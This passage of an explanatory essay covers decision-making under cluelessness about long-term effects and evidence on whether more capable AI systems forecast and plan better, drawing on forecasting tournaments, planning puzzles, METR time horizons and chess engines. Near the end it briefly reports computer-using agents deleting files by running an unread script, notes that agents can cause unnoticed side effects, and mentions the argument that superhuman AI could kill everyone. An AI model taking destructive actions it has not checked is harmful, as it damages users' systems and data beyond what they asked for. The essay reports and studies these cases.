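Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple". She thinks these pose no real problem, and that the serious problem is with "complex" cases. In a complex case, an agent has some reasons to think the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be much better, other reasons to think the same about the alternative, and no clear way to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

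Her main example is paying for insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators who recommend this base their calculations mainly on the young children it saves from dying of malaria. They leave out the effect on population size. Children who survive may later have children, but parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. If the population does grow, there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Emily Clough has raised a different concern, that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide fewer of them and citizens may stop demanding them from the government.

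In the simple case, each story about the consequences of one act had an exact counterpart about the other. The arguments that the world is overpopulated don't match the arguments that it is underpopulated in this way, so nothing justifies giving the two conclusions equal probability.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose the nets do 10 units of direct good, and their indirect effects will be either +40 or −40. If *p* is the probability that the indirect effects are good, the expected value of paying for nets is

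$$10 + 40p - 40(1-p) = 80p - 30$$

The expected value is 10 at *p* = 0.5, the same as the direct benefit, and negative if *p* is below 0.375. A donor who thinks the evidence supports anything from 0.3 to 0.7 gets expected values from −6 to 26, so she can't tell whether the donation does good on average.

An orthodox Bayesian would tell the donor to settle on one probability and act on it. Greaves grants that this may be correct, but explores the idea that the donor should keep the whole range of probabilities. The rule of maximising expected value then needs extending. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on *every* probability in the range, so the donor may give or not give. A restrictive rule forbids an act if some alternative is better on *any* of them, so both options are wrong. Greaves doesn't think either rule explains why such choices feel uncomfortable.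 Both treat the options alike, as if the donor were the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay when it could have picked one. Greaves finds a third rule more promising, on which there is no definite fact about whether the donor may give.

Greaves is unsure how deep the problem goes. People face choices with the same structure when they accept a job, have children or give up caffeine, and most manage without much distress. If being unable to weigh the reasons were enough to make people feel clueless, they should feel clueless about these choices too. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues, more pessimistically, that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would also bring back the problem for acts like helping the old lady.

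### Acting while clueless

In *Heuristics for Clueless Agents*, David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen (2020) ask how people should make ordinary decisions when those decisions may affect the distant future in unknown ways. People who wait until they know all the effects will never act, and trying to investigate them all would leave no time for anything else. Thorstad and Mogensen apply the distinction between the rationality of an act and the rationality of the procedure that leads to it. A procedure that simplifies the long-term effects, or ignores them entirely, can be rational. If a shopper can learn almost nothing about how her choice of bread will affect the next millennium, it is reasonable for her to choose by taste and price.

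This is convincing for bread but less so for a government choosing an energy policy, which has years to study the question and may affect people for centuries. Analysts who advise on such decisions often recommend *robust satisficing*, which means looking for a policy that meets a good-enough standard, an idea taken from Simon, in as many futures as possible. Mogensen and Thorstad examine the approach in *Tough Enough?* (2022).

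In this invented example, a coastal town must choose how to prepare for a rising sea. The first three columns of numbers show how well each plan works in each scenario. The last column gives the plan's expected value if the probabilities of a small, moderate and large rise are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Plan | Small rise | Moderate rise | Large rise | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sea wall | 100 | 50 | 10 | 67 |
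| Wall built in stages | 60 | 55 | 45 | 55.5 |
| Move inland | 20 | 45 | 80 | 39.5 |

The low wall has the highest expected value. But if the town counts any result of at least 40 as good enough, only the wall built in stages is good enough in all three scenarios. The town can also recommend the staged wall without agreeing on the probabilities. This is an advantage because if the probabilities were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, moving inland would have the highest expected value, at 57.5.

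Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing implicitly depends on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. The example shows how it might. Without the staged wall, the other two plans would each be good enough in two scenarios. If an analyst then divided "large rise" into "large" and "very large", moving inland would be good enough in three of the four scenarios and would be chosen, although nothing about the sea had changed. Counting scenarios treats them as equally important, which brings back the problem of the coloured books. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why the town should settle for good enough instead of choosing the *most* robust plan. The answer here depends on the standard, since raising it from 40 to 50 would leave the low wall and the staged wall tied.

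### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Every method so far starts from a list of possibilities. The bed-net donor can't weigh the arguments about population, but she knows what they are. *Unawareness* means that a possibility is missing from the list, as the bin for lined cups was for the woman who had never heard of it.

An agent can add a *catch-all hypothesis*, "something I haven't thought of", and give it a probability, so that she isn't certain her list is complete. But she also needs to know how well each act would turn out if the catch-all were true, and she can't work this out because the catch-all doesn't describe any particular situation. Suppose the town gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1 and reduces its other probabilities in proportion. The low wall still has the higher expected value unless the staged wall would do better by more than 103.5 in the unforeseen case, which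 nobody can judge without some idea of what that case is.

An agent also needs a way to revise its beliefs when it notices a new possibility. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning doesn't provide one, because it only moves probability among possibilities the agent has already considered. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, which keeps the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same ratio to each other when a new one is added. This is the reverse of what a Bayesian does when evidence rules out a possibility, which is to remove it and keep the probabilities of the remaining ones in the same ratio.

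For example, suppose a driver whose car won't start gives a flat battery a probability of 0.6 and a broken starter motor 0.4. A neighbour then mentions the immobiliser, an anti-theft device the driver didn't know the car had. The driver gives it a probability of 0.2 and divides the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of three to two, so the battery gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the starter motor gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The rule doesn't determine the 0.2, which the driver has to judge in some other way.

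Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can also change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose the driver favoured the battery because the dashboard lights were dim, and then realises that an immobiliser might dim them too. The dim lights are now weaker evidence of a flat battery, so the battery should become less likely relative to the starter motor, and 0.48 and 0.32 are no longer the right probabilities. A defender of the rule could say that the driver has both noticed a possibility and reassessed her evidence, and that the rule covers only the first. But people often do both at once, and then the rule gives them little help in deciding what to believe.

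None of this covers what an agent should do before she notices the missing possibility. In essays published in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that this is a fundamental problem for anyone who wants to improve the world impartially, counting everyone's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live. Such a person has to compare the effects of her acts across the whole future, including many she has never imagined or can describe only vaguely. DiGiovanni concludes that her expected values are too indeterminate to favour one act over another, and that she should suspend judgement about which is better overall.

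The simplest answer is that unforeseen consequences are as likely to favour one act as the other, so they cancel in expectation. This works in the old lady example because each story has an exact counterpart. It is harder to defend for a plan to influence a new technology or a country's laws, since the considerations people have noticed may not be representative of the rest. They may be the ones that are easiest to imagine, or that planners like to think about.

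A stronger reply is based on experience. Some strategies, such as saving money, keeping plans reversible and training capable people, have often helped when something unexpected happened. An agent can learn this without knowing what the next surprise will be. But the evidence covers only years or decades, and it usually shows that the strategies helped people achieve their own aims. We can infer very little from this about whether the world as a whole is better off over thousands of years because some group gained money or influence.

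An agent could also set aside the consequences she is clueless about and decide based on the rest. The donor would then pay for the nets, because they clearly help children at risk of malaria. This gives her a reason to act, but it doesn't show that she is doing what is best for everyone, as she wanted to. The answer may also depend on how she divides up the consequences. If she considers each person separately, the children who avoid malaria count clearly in favour of the nets. If she considers each country as a whole, she may be unsure about the overall effect on every country, which would leave her with no consequences to base a decision on.

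## Do more capable AI systems foresee more?

The limits on prediction apply to every reasoner, but they don't show how close people already are to them. If people are close, a far more capable AI system might foresee little that they don't, but otherwise it might foresee a great deal more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think AI could foresee much more than people can. They use chess as an example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The rules determine everything that can happen on the board, but no mind can trace it all, and neither can the chess program Stockfish. A stronger player knows more of what the rules imply. People playing Stockfish can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win, and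 Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of an AI that steers events in the real world.

In chess, however, players could in principle work out everything they don't know, while much of what happens in the world depends on facts that no amount of thought would reveal. The prediction about winning is harder to dismiss, because an agent that can keep adjusting its actions doesn't need to see far ahead to reach its goal.

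*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues for nearly the opposite conclusion, that machines with vastly more computing power might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. Its evidence comes from the chess program Stockfish, which chose moves in 100 middle-game positions with different limits on how many positions it could examine. Above about 500,000, doubling the limit changed its choice only about 5 per cent of the time. Raising the limit from $2^{23}$ to $2^{30}$ positions, a factor of 128, made it no more likely to choose one of the three best moves, as judged by a four-hour search.

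But Stockfish carried out the four-hour search, so the experiment couldn't detect good moves that Stockfish undervalues however long it searches. The paper mentions that AlphaZero, which judges positions with a neural network, had beaten Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. Small gains in foresight can also add up to a large advantage over an opponent. A player with a 5 per cent chance of finding a different move at each turn has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one in a 40-move game. The paper estimates that a player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games.

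Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has real limits but sees no reason to think that people are near them. Research suggests that human experts learn to predict well if the same signs reliably precede the same events and they soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters have both advantages, but intelligence analysts often have neither, since each case may be unique and they may never learn what happened.

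Whether a subject offers reliable signs depends partly on who is looking. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to include only about three causes and six steps. Sotala thinks a machine could include many more and investigate several of them at once.

Sotala doesn't think good forecasts always need a huge model. One of Klein's experts predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Unemployment rose more slowly than the expert expected, probably because the government closed fewer unproductive factories than it had said it would. Sotala suggests that adding the government's caution to the model might have improved it considerably. Even a forecaster with a larger memory would have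 had to think of that factor beforehand.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, argued in 2025 that much of the error in forecasting is unavoidable and that people are already close to the limit. In the same passage, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. Forecasting tournaments can test this prediction.

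### Forecasting world events

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions are "dataset questions" about figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and similar sites and are often about one-off events.

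The Forecasting Research Institute measures accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 points, about a year's progress at the time. The Institute expected the models to catch up around November 2026.

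More capable AI systems seem to have foreseen more in earlier comparisons. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In a preliminary ranking based only on dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

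The human side of this comparison is weak. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to revise them, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that only 39 superforecasters took part and that 57 of their market questions have been resolved.

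The market questions also come with a price, which already combines many people's predictions. Dominus compared 527 entries with the price each had been given. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after he corrected for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing demonstrably better.

ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Copying the price would have scored about 71. A high score on these questions can therefore reflect other people's foresight, even for the superforecasters, who also saw the prices.

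Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer comparison. A team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answers the same questions as the bots during the same season, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. The figures below, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), show how the ten best bots did as a team against the Pros. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

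| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead over the bots in the last two seasons was not statistically significant. On yes-or-no questions in spring 2026, the bots scored −2.51, which means that when the Pros gave a 70 per cent probability to the actual outcome, the bots typically gave about 68 per cent. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −14.8 on such questions, which corresponds to about 60 per cent.

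In the spring, Metaculus found that the bots did worst on multiple-choice questions, scoring −5.02, and beat the Pros on numerical questions, scoring +3.47. But there were only nine multiple-choice questions and 21 numerical ones. The Pros gave the better answer to 64 per cent of all questions, but the overall result was close because the bots often won by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

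On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. One man in Texas built the winning bot in under 150 hours. In July, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15 per cent. But a season has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal, and the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

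Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since the best bots have matched trained people without clearly passing them, although these scores combine geopolitics with subjects such as business and sport. It's too early to say the prediction was right, because bots on their way to a much higher standard would also match people at some point. Astral Codex Ten expects the next year or two to settle the question. If the bots' accuracy levels off near that of the best people, this will suggest that most of the remaining error is unavoidable, at least with the information forecasters now have.

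### Speed, breadth and distance

AI's clearest advantage in forecasting is speed. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, according to the Hindustan Times, while the company FutureSearch offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system produced an estimate of 7 per cent, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. The agreement is reassuring, but the forecasts' accuracy can't be judged until 2040.

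AI systems can also consult more evidence. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, it can do research that would take him a week. He now thinks this matters more than he once did, because people often rely on judgement only when a proper analysis would take too long. He also says the systems sometimes misapply probability, are overconfident, or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

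There is no comparable evidence that AI systems can forecast further ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest time spans. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

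### Planning puzzles of growing size

Puzzles with complete rules remove uncertainty about the world and test how many steps a model can work through. In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in 2024 that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98 per cent of small problems but only 24 per cent of larger ones that needed 20 to 40 steps. When they replaced the action names with unrelated words, leaving the structure unchanged, it solved 53 per cent of the small problems.

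Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested later models in 2025 on problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, an established planning program that searches for solutions. Disguising the names in the problems still reduced the models' scores, though less than in earlier studies. This wouldn't affect a search program, which works only from the rules. The models' lower scores suggest that they partly rely on recognising familiar kinds of problem.

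*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, started a dispute over how to interpret such failures. Its tests included the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution. Models that reason before answering did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number grew. They also began to write less reasoning near this point, and giving them the solution method hardly helped.

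Critics replied that the test did not separate planning from writing out a very long answer. A Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, which could exceed the length limit on a model's output, and the models could write a short program to print the solution. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same study had no solution. A follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), partly supported both sides. Models solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the impossible ones were left out, but still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with around eight discs, even when they could give the answer in stages.

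A small error rate can explain much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 36 per cent chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten discs, and practically no chance of completing the moves for 15. Late in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported a system that solved the puzzle with 20 discs, making more than a million moves without an error. The system asked a language model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers.

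However, the researchers had told the model how to choose each move. A simple rule solves the Tower of Hanoi one step at a time, so following it requires no looking ahead. The million moves show that a system can carry out a long procedure reliably, but they are little evidence of whether it can trace the consequences of an unfamiliar act.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and how often an AI system succeeds at each. The system's "50 per cent time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. This doesn't measure how far ahead the system can foresee, though its name may suggest otherwise. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its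 tasks couldn't measure longer horizons reliably.

A task that takes a person 16 hours may not require anyone to look 16 hours ahead. A programmer can write a few lines, run them and fix any errors, hundreds of times. Each decision requires looking only a short way ahead because the programmer quickly sees what went wrong. By contrast, releasing a newly bred insect into the wild takes only a moment, but the person deciding whether to do it may have to consider decades of consequences.

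The time-horizon measure also doesn't cover side effects. An agent passes a task by producing the required result, so its score may not suffer if it also fills a shared disk or changes a setting that another program depends on. A longer time horizon is good evidence that a system can keep a project on course and recover from mistakes, but it doesn't show that the system notices more of the project's effects on everything else.

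### Strong play without search

Greater capability sometimes makes looking ahead less necessary. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to play chess without searching through possible continuations. They used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate about 15 billion moves from 10 million games, and the network learned to predict these evaluations. It estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people.

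Stockfish had done most of the searching beforehand, spending a twentieth of a second on each of the 15 billion evaluations, or about 24 years of computing in total. The network compressed the results into a form it could use instantly, just as an agent with a wired-in action has done its thinking in advance.

The network may also look ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied Leela, another chess program whose network can play without an explicit search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. When they disrupted the activity related to that later move, the network chose its current move less well.

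Learned judgement is less dependable outside the situations it came from. Ruoss and colleagues found that their network sometimes wandered aimlessly in easily won positions, because it rated so many moves as nearly certain to win that it didn't favour those that finished the game. It also couldn't avoid a draw by repetition, because its input included only the current position, not earlier ones. In 2025 Mészáros and colleagues tested a similar network on unusual positions and on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting places. The network almost always made legal moves and adapted to some extent, but it played worse than programs that search. Those programs can work out the consequences of a strange position from the rules, while the network relies on the position's resemblance to those it learned from.

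### Predicting the effects of an action

Questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about whether something will happen, but someone choosing an action needs to know what will happen *if* she takes it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with the Forecasting Research Institute, says AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts thought the systems had probably improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

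Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong this year. In a weak economy, the opposition has an 80 per cent chance of winning the election, and the chance of a slump next year is 60 per cent whoever wins. In a strong economy, the chances are 20 and 10 per cent. The probability of a slump is 50 per cent if the opposition wins and 20 per cent if it loses, but the election result does not cause this difference. A weak economy makes both an opposition win and a slump more likely.

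A forecaster can remove this distortion by considering weak and strong economies separately. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to judge one by one but not for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten says that at least one company tries something like this, but that there are no studies of how well it works. The method corrects only for factors that someone has thought to include.

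Such answers are hard to check because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The Institute plans to get round this with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, then compare an AI system's prediction of the change's effects with its actual effects. They hope the difference in difficulty between ordinary and causal questions will be similar in the real world.

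Direct tests of whether AI agents foresee the side effects of their own actions seem to be rare. In the experiment where computer-using agents deleted files by running a script they hadn't read, the researchers recorded what the agents did but not what they expected to happen. Researchers could test foresight more directly by having an agent list everything it expects an action to change, carrying out the action on a copy of a computer, and comparing the list with what changed. They would need to count false alarms as well as omissions, because an agent could otherwise do well by listing everything.

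Forecasting scores are a poor substitute for such a test, because someone else chooses the questions in a tournament, whereas an agent has to think of the possible side effects itself. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can write their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the answers. Scoring those probabilities would not show which important questions the model had failed to ask.
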